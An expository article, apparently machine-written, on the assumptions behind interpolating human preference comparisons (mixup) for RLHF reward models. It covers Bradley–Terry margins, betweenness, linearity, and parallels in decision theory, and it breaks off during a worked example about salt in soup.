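# What interpolating human preference data assumes about the geometry of values

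## Human comparisons, reward models and mixup

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, fit a function that scores outputs in line with those preferences, and then train the system to produce high-scoring outputs. The technique became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into something people can use.

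Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use data augmentation to make extra ones from those they already have. They average two outputs or two records, or change one output slightly, and use a rule to assign the label. Nobody judged the new item, so the rule amounts to an assumption about how value changes between the items people did judge.

### What people compare

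A comparison is a record that a person preferred one item to another. Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer or a graceful movement, but most people can tell which of two is better. A numerical score would carry more information in principle, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In their simulated robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores when a computer generated both without error, probably because the scores varied so much in size. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

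Lambert gives a typical chatbot comparison in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. Two models answered the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming verses and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and centers on the fish's three-second memory, which makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Neither is correct or incorrect. A labeller picks one, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Lambert notes that developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen answer was only judged better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

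For robots, the items are segments, short stretches of a trajectory (the sequence of states, with or without actions, that an agent passes through). Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. They recorded a preference for either clip as a label of 1 or 0 and a tie as an even split, and they dropped pairs that people could not compare. With 900 such judgments, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

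An hour of human comparisons costs little, but preference data for language models is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and says that teams throw out a good part of the early batches. Augmentation is meant to reduce this expense.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a function trained on comparisons that gives each item a score, called its reward. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength $p$ and puts the probability that a judge prefers A to B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, $p=e^{r}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ leaves

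$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(m),\qquad m=r_A-r_B .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is the margin, the reward of the first item minus the reward of the second. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A margin of 2 gives $1/(1+e^{-2})=1/1.135=0.88$, so the model predicts that people will pick the first item about 88 times in 100. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because items that score 105 and 103 have the same margin as items that score 5 and 3.

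Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. With the chosen item first, each comparison contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$. At a margin of 2 the loss is 0.13. Had the person picked the other item, it would have been 2.13, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The same loss extends to a soft label, a number $y$ between 0 and 1 read as the probability that the first item is preferred:

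$$\ell(m,y)=-\,y\log\sigma(m)-(1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr).$$

The loss is smallest where $\sigma(m)=y$. A label of exactly 1 pushes the margin up without limit, a label of 0.88 pulls it towards 2, and a tie pulls it towards 0. Setting a soft label therefore sets a target margin, which matters a good deal when a rule chooses the label.

The reward comes from a neural network. For chatbots, as Lambert explains, developers usually take a language model, feed it the request and the answer, and add a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state (the vector it computes at the end of the text) into one number. Christiano and colleagues gave every time step a reward and summed the rewards over each segment, so a 25-step segment that is better by 0.08 at each step has a margin of 2. They also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the predicted probability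 at that margin from 0.88 to 0.84.

All of this assumes that a single scale exists. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits all three choices. Lambert points out that preferences can be cyclic like this, and that they change over time and depend on how the question is framed. The Bradley–Terry model is a useful approximation, and the methods in later sections build on it.

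### Loss at the labelled points and loss around them

Averaged over the data, the loss is the empirical risk,

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is a labelled example, $y_i$ its label and $f$ the model. Only the $n$ labelled points count. Two models that agree at those points have the same empirical risk however wildly they differ everywhere else, and a large network can simply memorise its examples.

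Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaced each point with a small cloud. The vicinal risk averages the loss over a neighbourhood $P_{x_i}$ of each example:

$$R_{\text{vic}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell\bigl(f(x),y_i\bigr)\,dP_{x_i}(x).$$

The obvious cloud to use around an example is a Gaussian, which in practice means adding random noise to the example and keeping its label. As the width of the cloud goes to zero, the risk reduces to the empirical risk.

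The effect of the cloud is easiest to see for a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ with squared error. Noise of variance $s^2$ in each coordinate adds exactly $s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the risk, because the noise averages to zero but its square does not. The extra term penalizes steepness, so in this case training on noisy copies is equivalent to ridge regression, a method statisticians already knew.

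The gain was largest when labels were scarce. On a breast-cancer dataset with ten training examples, a tuned support vector machine (a standard classifier) had an error of 11.1%. Chapelle and colleagues cut this to 9.6% by using clouds whose width depended on the distance to neighbouring examples. With eighty examples, the error fell from 4.0% to 3.7%.

The data do not determine how far a neighbourhood reaches or what label holds inside it, so someone has to choose both. A vicinal assumption is a rule for what label holds at points near or between the labelled examples. In the Gaussian case, the rule is that the label stays the same nearby.

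### The mixup recipe

*mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) creates training examples along the straight line between two existing examples, rather than close to a single one. The label changes in proportion to the position along that line.

1. Choose a positive number $\alpha$, which controls how strongly to blend.
2. Take two labelled examples at random, $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$.
3. Draw a mixing ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$.
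4. Blend the examples: $\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$.
5. Blend the labels with the same ratio: $\tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$.
6. Train on $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$ in place of the originals.

With $\alpha=1$, every mixing ratio is equally likely. With $\alpha=0.2$, a value that worked on a large image dataset, about two thirds of the draws land within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so most blends are close to one of the originals. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, the procedure approaches ordinary training. Large values of $\alpha$ give mostly half-and-half blends.

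Suppose $x_i=(2,0,4)$ has label 1, $x_j=(0,6,2)$ has label 0, and the draw is $\lambda=0.7$. The blended vector is

$$0.7\,(2,0,4)+0.3\,(0,6,2)=(1.4,\;1.8,\;3.4),$$

and its label is $0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$. Nobody looked at $(1.4, 1.8, 3.4)$ and said 0.7. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, bring this into the open by writing one ratio for the data and a separate one for the label. Standard mixup sets the two equal, and that equality is its vicinal assumption.

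Mixup works well on images. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it cut one network's error on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, from 25.6% to 21.1%. When they replaced half the labels in the ten-class version with random ones, ordinary training ended at 44.6% error and mixup at 12.7%. This makes mixup attractive to anyone with noisy human labels. There were exceptions, such as a small network that got slightly worse at recognizing spoken commands.

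Blending the labels accounts for part of mixup's improvement. On the ten-class image dataset, blending both images and labels reduced the error from 5.53% to 4.24%, while blending only the images and keeping the label of the nearer one reduced it to 5.17%. Adding Gaussian noise instead did not reduce the error at the same training settings, and larger amounts increased it.

But lower error on real pictures is not evidence that 0.7 was the right label for the blend, because a wrong label can also help, for instance by discouraging overconfidence. Mixup changes what the model learns even at the original points. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example with data at $x=-1$, where a quarter of labels are positive, and at $x=1$, where three quarters are. Ordinary logistic training reproduces both frequencies exactly, while mixup gives a shallower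 curve, with both predictions closer to one half.

### Three things one can blend

Mixup was designed for single examples with class labels. A preference comparison has more parts, so "mixing preference data" can refer to three different operations.

One can blend the two items within a comparison. If a person preferred trajectory A to trajectory B, a trajectory C halfway between them yields two new comparisons, A over C and C over B, provided C is worse than A and better than B.

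Mixup can blend two whole comparisons. If A against B has label 1 and D against E has label 0, averaging A with D and B with E, with a weight of 0.7 on the first comparison, gives a new pair with the soft label 0.7. The two original comparisons may be unrelated.

One can also blend the labels of different people who judged the same thing. If seven people in ten prefer A to B, the soft label is 0.7. This creates no new item, so it needs no assumption about what lies between A and B. The image dataset CIFAR-10H, which Collins and colleagues use, pools the answers of about 51 people per picture in this way. Pooling instead requires deciding whose answers count and how to combine them when people disagree.

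The loss function treats the label 0.7 the same way in the last two cases, even though it is a tally of what people said in one and the result of a random draw in the other.

### Where the midpoint lies

To average two items, we have to represent each one as numbers, which makes it a point in a space. The numbers might be pixel values, joint angles, or an embedding, the vector a model uses to represent a text or an image. Reward is then like a height above each point, and the heights form a surface. The geometry of values here means the shape of that surface, or how reward changes as we move from one item towards another. Reward might rise steadily, level off, peak halfway or drop sharply.

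The space does not come with the preferences. Researchers pick it, and the pick decides what "halfway" means. Take two answers to the same question, one 100 words long and one 400. If an embedding consists of a single coordinate, the number of words, the midpoint is an answer of 250 words. If another embedding records the logarithm of the number of words, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac12(\log 100+\log 400)=\log 200,$$

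an answer of 200 words. Both embeddings carry the same information and put all texts in the same order. But a rule that gives the midpoint the average of the two rewards makes a claim about 250-word answers in one space and about 200-word answers in the other. If readers value those lengths differently, the two claims cannot both be true.

A continuous function from one embedding to another preserves the midpoint of every pair of points only if it is affine, meaning a linear map plus a shift. Rotating or stretching the space therefore preserves midpoints, but bending it moves some of them. Real embeddings seem to differ by more than a rotation. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) compares the overall shape of many text-embedding models, partly through the distances between pairs of texts, which a rotation would not change. The models cluster by family more than by size.

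The choice of where to interpolate arises even inside one network. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) applies the mixup recipe to a layer picked at random for each training step. When Zhang and colleagues tried fixed layers on the ten-class pictures, the error ranged from 4.44% to 5.95%, and the worst layer gave a higher error than no mixing. In chatbot reward models, the last step is linear, so the reward changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two final hidden states, whatever people would think of the points in between. The reward need not change at a constant rate along such lines in earlier layers.

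Text poses a further difficulty because the midpoint of two embeddings may not be the embedding of any sensible text. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) turned points between two sentences back into words. In an ordinary autoencoder (a network that compresses a text and then reconstructs it), the path from a sentence about buying groceries to one about a favourite animal passed through "horses are to buy any animal". A variational autoencoder, which they trained to fill its space smoothly, gave grammatical sentences all along its paths, but on one path a speaker who wants to be with someone became, in a single step, one who does not. Interpolated sentences can therefore all be grammatical and still change meaning suddenly, which would matter to a judge.

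*Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) finds that curved surfaces fit clouds of paraphrase embeddings better than flat ones, including on held-out sentences. A straight line between two paraphrases can therefore leave the cloud.

Better autoencoders have not removed the problem. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) turns a small language model into an autoencoder that reproduces up to 97% of documents word for word and still recovers the text almost perfectly after a little random noise is added to the embedding. But the midpoint between two different texts, though it usually decodes into fluent prose, seldom decodes into anything like an average of their meanings. More often, the result keeps the sentence structure of one or both originals and swaps the people, the actions or the reasons.

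## What a mixed comparison says about reward

The label on a blended item is right only if people's reward behaves in a particular way around the items they judged. Reward here means the score that would reproduce people's own choices under the Bradley–Terry model, not the output of a trained network. Write $a$ and $b$ for the vectors of the winner and the loser in a comparison, $r$ for the reward, $m=r(a)-r(b)$ for the margin, and

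$$x_\lambda=\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b$$

for the blend with mixing ratio $\lambda$.

Researchers label new items in three main ways. They change the items slightly and keep the old label, rank a blend of the winner and loser between them, or give the blend the weighted average of the two rewards. Each method specifies more about the new item than the previous one, and requires stronger assumptions about the reward.

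### Keeping the label after a small change

Suppose we move both items a little and still record that the first is better. This is safe if the reward cannot change by as much as the margin over the distance moved. The usual way to limit such changes is a Lipschitz bound, a constant $L$ for which

$$|r(x)-r(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for all items $x$ and $y$. If neither item moves farther than $\varepsilon$, the winner loses at most $L\varepsilon$ and the loser gains at most $L\varepsilon$. The new margin is therefore at least $m-2L\varepsilon$, and the label survives whenever $m>2L\varepsilon$. With $L=5$ and a margin of 2, each item can move any distance below 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, the limit is 0.01. If people are indifferent between the items, no distance is safe.

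A recorded comparison does not include the margin between the two items' rewards. At a margin of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people pick the better item only about 52 times in 100, but the record looks the same as one with a margin of 5. A researcher who adds the same noise to every comparison will flip some of the close ones without knowing which. People are also most likely to have ranked the items wrongly in these close comparisons.

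Soft labels are less sensitive than hard labels to small changes in the margin. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so a change of at most $2L\varepsilon$ in the margin changes the probability by at most $L\varepsilon/2$. With $L=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that bound is 0.125 for any margin, so a tie labelled 0.5 stays between 0.375 and 0.625.

Random noise makes the Lipschitz bound looser in higher dimensions, because the length of the noise grows with the number of coordinates. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate has a typical length of 0.2 in 16 dimensions and 3.2 in 4,096. With $L=5$, the bound allows the reward of a single item to change by 16 in 4,096 dimensions, which is too loose to be useful. But the bound covers the worst case, where the noise points in the direction that changes the reward most, and random noise almost never does. If the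 reward is linear with the same $L$, the noise typically changes it by about 0.25 in either space, since nearly all of the movement is in directions that don't affect the reward. An augmentation can therefore be much safer than the bound suggests. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) proves a bound of this type for perturbed embeddings, with an extra term for the error of the network that produces them.

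### Ranking the blend between winner and loser

A small change stays close to an item somebody judged. A half-and-half blend may be far from both. To record that the winner beats the blend and the blend beats the loser, we need

$$r(a)>r(x_\lambda)>r(b)\qquad\text{for } 0<\lambda<1 .$$

Economists call the corresponding condition on gambles betweenness, and the name fits here too.

Neither betweenness nor the Lipschitz bound implies the other. A reward that decreases slowly except for a sudden jump down at the midpoint satisfies betweenness but has no Lipschitz bound. Betweenness fails for a reward that rises gently to a peak in the middle, even though that reward has a Lipschitz bound.

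If the rule applies only to one pair of items, the reward can rise and fall between them as long as it stays within the range set by the endpoints. Applying the rule to the blends as well rules this out. The blend with $\lambda=0.3$ lies between the blend with $\lambda=0.7$ and the loser, so it has to rank below the 0.7 blend. The same holds for any two points on the segment, so the reward is monotone along it, falling from winner to loser. Steinwart (2015), in *Representation of Quasi-Monotone Functionals by Families of Separating Hyperplanes*, proves more generally, with ties allowed, that a function stays between its endpoint values on every segment exactly when it is monotone on every segment.

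Betweenness determines the order of the three items' rewards but not the distances between them. If the winner has a reward of 2 and the loser 0, the midpoint could have a reward of 1.9 or 0.1. People would prefer the winner to the midpoint 52 times in 100 in the first case and 87 times in 100 in the second. A researcher who wants a soft label for the new comparison therefore also has to assume something about the distances.

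### Giving the blend the average reward

The strongest of the three assumptions is that reward is affine along the segment:

$$r(x_\lambda)=\lambda r(a)+(1-\lambda)r(b).$$

The winner's margin over the blend is then $(1-\lambda)m$, and the blend's margin over the loser is $\lambda m$. With $m=2$ and $\lambda=0.7$, these are 0.6 and 1.4. People would prefer the winner to the blend 65 times in 100, the blend to the loser 80 times in 100, and the winner to the loser 88 times in 100.

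So every comparison made this way is closer than the one it came from. If a researcher gives the new comparisons hard labels of 1, the order is right, but training pushes up a margin of 0.6 just as it would a margin of 6. The soft labels would be 0.65 and 0.80, and computing them requires knowing $m$.

In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) average the trajectories of a learner and an expert and set the reward target for each average in proportion to the mixing ratio. They point out that the resulting rankings are true if the expert's reward is linear in the observations. Ranking the blends requires only betweenness, though, while scoring them in proportion to the mixing ratio requires linearity.

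If reward is affine along every segment, it is affine everywhere, so $r(x)=w\cdot x+c$ for some fixed weights $w$ and constant $c$. A one-unit increase in a given coordinate then always changes reward by the same amount, whatever the starting point and the other coordinates are. Few people would describe their values as a weighted sum of pixels or joint angles. The assumption is more plausible for an embedding that a network has learned for this purpose, but it is then a hypothesis about the embedding as much as about people.

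### Betweenness for every pair makes indifference flat

A continuous reward that satisfies betweenness for every pair of items is tightly constrained, even though betweenness looks much weaker than linearity because it does not fix the spacing of rewards.

If people value two items $x$ and $y$ equally, any blend of the two is exactly as good as they are. When something worse than $y$ exists, moving $y$ slightly towards it gives $y'$, which is slightly worse than both $x$ and $y$. Any blend of $x$ and $y'$ has to rank below $x$ and above $y'$. Because reward is continuous, shrinking the move to zero shows that the blend of $x$ and $y$ can be neither better than $x$ nor worse than $y$, which are equally good. If nothing is worse than $y$, the same argument works with a better item. *A Simple Proof of the Representation Theorem for Betweenness Preferences* (Akita, 2024) uses this argument as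 a first step.

The set of items with a given reward therefore contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. It also has no thickness. If a solid ball of items were all equally good, we could blend the item at the centre with a better one outside the ball. Blends close to the centre would still be inside the ball, and so tied with the centre, when they should be better than it. The set is therefore flat, which makes it a straight contour line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general.

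Straight contours rule out preferences in which people have an ideal point and like items less the farther they are from it. The contours of those preferences are circles, and the midpoint of two equally good items is better than both. More generally, if betweenness holds for every pair, no item in the interior of the space can be the best, so there can't be a right amount of anything. If an interior item were the best, we could draw a line from any worse item through it to a point just beyond it, and the best item would lie between two others without ranking between them.

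On the whole of a finite-dimensional space, the contours must also be parallel. Two lines in a plane that are not parallel meet somewhere, and an item at the meeting point would have two different rewards. With parallel contours, only the position at right angles to them matters, so

$$r(x)=h(w\cdot x)$$

for some direction $w$ and some increasing function $h$ of one variable. This is the known result on quasilinear functions, the name that teaching notes from the University of Oslo give to functions that are both quasiconcave and quasiconvex. (Economists also use "quasilinear" for preferences that are linear in money, which is something else.) Steinwart states it for continuous functions and traces it to Thompson and Parke (1973), in *Some Properties of Generalized Concave Functions*, who found that functions with both properties are closely related to monotone functions of a single variable.

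A continuous reward on the whole space that satisfies betweenness everywhere therefore ranks items in the same order as a linear reward. The function $h$ changes only the spacing between rewards. If $h$ is the exponential function and two items have linear scores of 0 and 2, their rewards are 1 and 7.39. Their midpoint has a reward of 2.72, while the average of the two rewards is 4.19.

Real items do not fill the whole space, since pixel values and joint angles have limits. On a bounded convex region, the contours still have to be flat but need not be parallel, because they can meet outside the region. Consider items with two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1, and let

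$$r(u,v)=\frac{v}{1+u}.$$

The items with reward $t$ lie on the straight line $v=t(1+u)$. These lines all pass through the point $(-1,0)$, which is outside the square. Betweenness holds for every pair with different rewards. The item $(0,1)$ has reward 1 and $(1,0)$ has reward 0, while their midpoint has reward $0.5/1.5=1/3$. Rescaling can't make this reward linear, because a linear function has parallel contours and rescaling doesn't move contours.

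The example can also be written as $v-tu=t$. For each reward level $t$, the left side is a linear score whose weight on $u$ depends on $t$. Akita proves that this form is general. On any compact convex set, the result covers every preference that is complete, transitive, continuous and not indifferent between everything. Such a preference satisfies betweenness exactly when a family of linear scores, one for each level, can represent it. An item's reward is the level $t$ at which its score equals $t$.

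Betweenness needs to hold only for the pairs that a method blends. If a researcher mixes only the winner and loser of the same comparison, it needs to hold only along the segments joining those two responses. Standard mixup pairs examples at random, so the segments soon criss-cross the region where the data lie.

### When the reward is a sum over time steps

If the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its steps, as in the model of Christiano and colleagues, there is no gap between betweenness and linearity. For any two states $p$ and $q$, a two-step segment that visits $p$ and then $q$ ties with one that visits $q$ and then $p$, because both have a total reward of $r(p)+r(q)$.

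Averaging them step by step gives a segment that spends both steps at the midpoint of $p$ and $q$. If betweenness holds for every pair of segments, the average of two tied segments has to tie with them:

$$2\,r\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)=r(p)+r(q).$$

The reward of the midpoint is therefore the average of the two rewards. Since this holds for any two states, the reward function must be affine if it is continuous. Anyone who assumes that averaged trajectories rank in the right order is also assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that reward is an affine function of the state.

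Suppose the state is a robot's walking speed, and people give 1 metre per second a reward of 0 and 3 metres per second a reward of 2. Then 2 metres per second must have a reward of 1. If it were 1.5, two steps at that speed would total 3, while the uneven walks (1 then 3, or 3 then 1) would each total 2. The argument depends on blending a segment with its reverse, and a real robot cannot run many of its movements backwards, so a given dataset may contain few such pairs. A method that treats betweenness as a general rule still has to apply it to them.

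### Blending two whole comparisons

Now take two comparisons, $a_1$ against $b_1$ with margin $m_1$ and $a_2$ against $b_2$ with margin $m_2$. If the reward is linear, blending them gives a pair with the margin

$$\bigl[\lambda r(a_1)+(1-\lambda)r(a_2)\bigr]-\bigl[\lambda r(b_1)+(1-\lambda)r(b_2)\bigr]=\lambda m_1+(1-\lambda)m_2 ,$$

so the margins average with the same weights as the items.

Betweenness is not enough for this, even when both comparisons point the same way. In the example with $r=v/(1+u)$, let the two comparisons be

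- $(0,\,0.6)$ against $(1,\,1)$, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and
- $(1,\,0.2)$ against $(0,\,0.05)$, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.05.

The first item is better in both pairs. Blending the pairs half and half gives $(0.5,\,0.4)$ against $(0.5,\,0.525)$, with rewards of 0.27 and 0.35, so the first item is now worse, but mixup would still label the blended pair 1. This is the arithmetic of Simpson's paradox, in which one hospital can have better results than another for both mild and severe cases but worse results overall.

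The reversal cannot happen if the reward has the form $h(w\cdot x)$, where $h$ preserves order. Each first item then has a higher linear score than the second, so the average of the first items has a higher score, and a higher reward, than the average of the second items. This argument only covers comparisons that agree. When they disagree, the outcome depends on the sizes of the margins, and the margin of the mixed comparison is the average of the original margins only if $h$ is a straight line.

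Even if the reward is linear, so that the margins average, the labels do not. If two comparisons have margins of 4 and −1, people would choose the first item 98 times in 100 in one and 27 times in 100 in the other. At a mixing ratio of 0.5, the blended pair has a margin of 1.5, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.63, and averaging the hard labels, 1 and 0, gives 0.5. Training on these three values would push the margin toward 1.5, 0.51 and 0 respectively.

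| How the label is set | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average the margins, then apply $\sigma$ | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Average the two probabilities | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Average the hard labels | 0.50 | 0.30 |

At a mixing ratio of 0.3, the rules give different answers about which item is better. A linear reward implies that people would choose the first item 62 times in 100, while the standard mixup label of 0.3 implies that they would choose it 30 times in 100.

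The mismatch arises because the logistic function is curved. At a margin of 4 the function is nearly flat, so additional margin barely changes the probability, and averaging probabilities hides how strong that preference was. Near zero the function is almost straight, so the mismatch becomes negligible. For example, margins of 0.4 and −0.1 give 0.537 whether one averages the margins or the probabilities.

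Collecting more votes with hard labels does not help. A single vote is 1 with probability $\sigma(m)$, so the expected average of two votes is the average of their two probabilities. Over many repetitions of the example, the blended labels would average 0.63, which is the wrong value.

One might hope that the errors cancel when strong preferences in both directions are equally common. Suppose that both margins have the same size $M$, with one pointing each way, and that the votes follow them. The blended margin is $(2\lambda-1)M$, and the mixup label is $\lambda$. They match only if

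$$M=\frac{1}{2\lambda-1}\,\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

This gives a margin of 2.1 at a mixing ratio of 0.7, 2.7 at 0.9 and 4.7 at 0.99. Any margin works at 0.5, by symmetry, but no single margin makes the mixup label right for every mixing ratio, even when the reward is linear.

Linear reward therefore does not by itself justify linear labels. People's choice probabilities would also have to rise linearly with the reward margin, and under the Bradley–Terry model they do not. The rule consistent with that model is to average the log-odds, $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$, and convert the result back into a probability. This requires soft labels strictly between 0 and 1, because a hard label has infinite log-odds. With one vote per comparison, every label is hard, so the rule cannot be used unless a reward model supplies estimates of the margins.

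The order in which we write the items also matters, even though a preference for $b_2$ over $a_2$ is the same fact in either order. If we write the chosen item first in both comparisons, the margins in the example become 4 and 1, their average is 2.5, and people would choose the first blended item 92 times in 100. The blended items are different from before because $a_1$ is now mixed with $b_2$. Every comparison stored this way has a label of 1, so the mixup label is 1 whatever the mixing ratio.

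### Blended items and gambles

A well-known theorem shows value to be linear in mixtures, which can look like support for interpolation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The linearity comes from the independence condition. If someone prefers gamble P to gamble Q, they must also prefer "P with probability $\lambda$, otherwise S" to "Q with probability $\lambda$, otherwise S", for any third gamble S. The value of a gamble that gives $a$ with probability $\lambda$ and $b$ otherwise is then $\lambda u(a)+(1-\lambda)u(b)$, where $u$ is the person's utility.

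The formula is the same as the one for the average reward of a blend, but here it applies to a coin toss between two items. A coin toss between a 100-word answer and a 400-word answer gives the reader one of the two, never a 250-word answer. A reader who finds 100 words too thin, 400 too long and 250 about right can still satisfy every condition of the theorem. The argument for independence also depends on chance. If the coin comes up for S, it makes no difference whether P or Q was the alternative, so S should not affect the choice between them. In a blended item, both ingredients are present, and each can change the other's value.

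*Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2015) distinguishes the two kinds of mixture in finance. An investor can split money between two assets, which averages the payoffs in every possible state of the world, or pick one of the two at random, which averages the probabilities. Suppose one asset pays 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, another pays 100 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. If the utility of money is its square root, each asset has an expected utility of 5. Tossing a coin to choose between them also has an expected utility of 5, as independence requires. Holding half of each pays 50 in any weather, which has a utility of 7.07. The investor's preferences are therefore linear in probabilities but far from linear in blends of payoffs.

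Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, dropped independence for mixtures of probabilities, required it for direct mixtures of payments instead, and obtained a new and coherent theory of choice. Safra and Segal (1998), in *Dual Betweenness*, generalized this theory with a betweenness axiom that also applies to the random payments rather than to their probability distributions. Their axiom is closer to what mixup needs than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it is about blended sums of money and gives no reason to expect betweenness to hold for blended images or sentences.

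Mixup in fact contains one mixture of each kind. The loss from a soft label is linear in the label, so for any margin $m$,

$$\ell\bigl(m,\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2\bigr)=\lambda\,\ell(m,y_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(m,y_2).$$

Training on the blended label is the same, on average, as training on one of the two original labels chosen at random, with the blend weights as probabilities. The item being labeled, however, is an actual blend of the two original items.

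### Betweenness and convex preferences in economics

Economists arrived at betweenness by weakening independence. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, kept the ordinary conditions on ordering and continuity and replaced independence with an axiom that he credits to Chew Soo Hong: if P is better than Q, any probability mixture of them is worse than P and better than Q. He found the same flat geometry as above. The sets of equally good gambles are hyperplanes, and they are parallel if the person maximizes expected utility. Probabilities lie in a bounded region, so there is room for them to tilt. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives the formula for one such family, Chew's weighted utility:

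$$V(p)=\frac{\sum_x u(x)\,w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_x w(x)\,p(x)} .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of prize $x$ and $w(x)$ is a positive weight. It is a ratio of two linear functions, like $v/(1+u)$.

The mathematics does not require the points to be gambles. *Mixture-betweenness* (Payró, 2025) proves a general representation theorem for such preferences that applies across many domains. But the reasons for accepting the axiom are about chance. Dekel argued that betweenness helps to guarantee that games have an equilibrium when players randomize, and that people who decide in stages stick to their plans as uncertainty resolves. These arguments give no reason to think that an average of two robot movements should rank between them.

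*Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports that violations of the axiom are widespread in experiments, even for gambles, and rules out cyclic preferences as their cause. The violations were less systematic when the mixture was presented as a gamble whose prizes are other gambles, so people may rank the same mixture differently depending on how it is described. Theories with one more parameter than expected utility, including two that weight probabilities nonlinearly, fitted data from nine studies much better than expected utility did.

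For blended goods, economists normally assume something else. Preferences are convex if, whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$, every blend of the two is at least as good as $y$. As De Giorgi and Mahmoud set out, this is equivalent to a quasiconcave utility:

$$u\bigl(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y\bigr)\ge\min\{u(x),u(y)\}.$$

If preferences are convex, a blend of two options is at least as good as the worse one, but it can be better than both. Suppose someone's utility is the amount of bread times the amount of cheese. One unit of bread with nine of cheese is worth 9, and so is nine of bread with one of cheese. An equal blend of these baskets has five of each and is worth 25. Betweenness rules this out, because it requires a blend of two equally good baskets to be exactly as good as they are.

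Suppose a researcher ranks a blend between the winner and the loser. If preferences are convex, the blend is therefore at least as good as the loser, but it may also be better than the winner, which would make half of the ranking wrong. This is most likely when the two originals were nearly equal, because even a small gain from mixing would then put the blend on top.

Other blends are worse than both originals. For example, Bowman and colleagues found a garbled sentence about horses between two ordinary ones, and most readers would rank it below both. The winner does beat such a blend, but so does the loser, so a comparison that ranks the blend above the loser is wrong.

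## When mixed labels are wrong and whether that harms the model

Mixup mislabels blends for many reasonable preferences, such as wanting a moderate amount of something, insisting on a minimum, needing two qualities together, or putting one value strictly before another. In each case, a short calculation gives both the label mixup assigns and the label the preferences imply.

### Three values that do not average

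Let $x$ be the amount of salt in a soup, from 0 for none to 1 for far too much, and let the reward be

$$r(x)=-(x-0.5)^2 .$$

The soups at the two extremes both have a reward of −0.25, so mixup also gives their half-and-half blend a reward of −0.25. But that blend has exactly the right amount of salt, so its true reward is 0. Ranking a blend between the two originals can also give the wrong order. Soups with salt levels of 0 and 0.9 have rewards of −0.25 and −0.16, while their midpoint, at 0.45, has a reward of −0.0025, which is higher than both.

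For this function, the mixed label minus the true reward is $-\lambda(1-\lambda)(a-b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two amounts of salt. This difference does not depend on where the peak is, so the label is too low even when both soups are on the same side of the peak. For soups with 0 and 0.4, the mixed label at the midpoint is −0.13 and the true reward is −0.09. The label still ranks the midpoint correctly between the two soups, but the spacing between the rewards is wrong.

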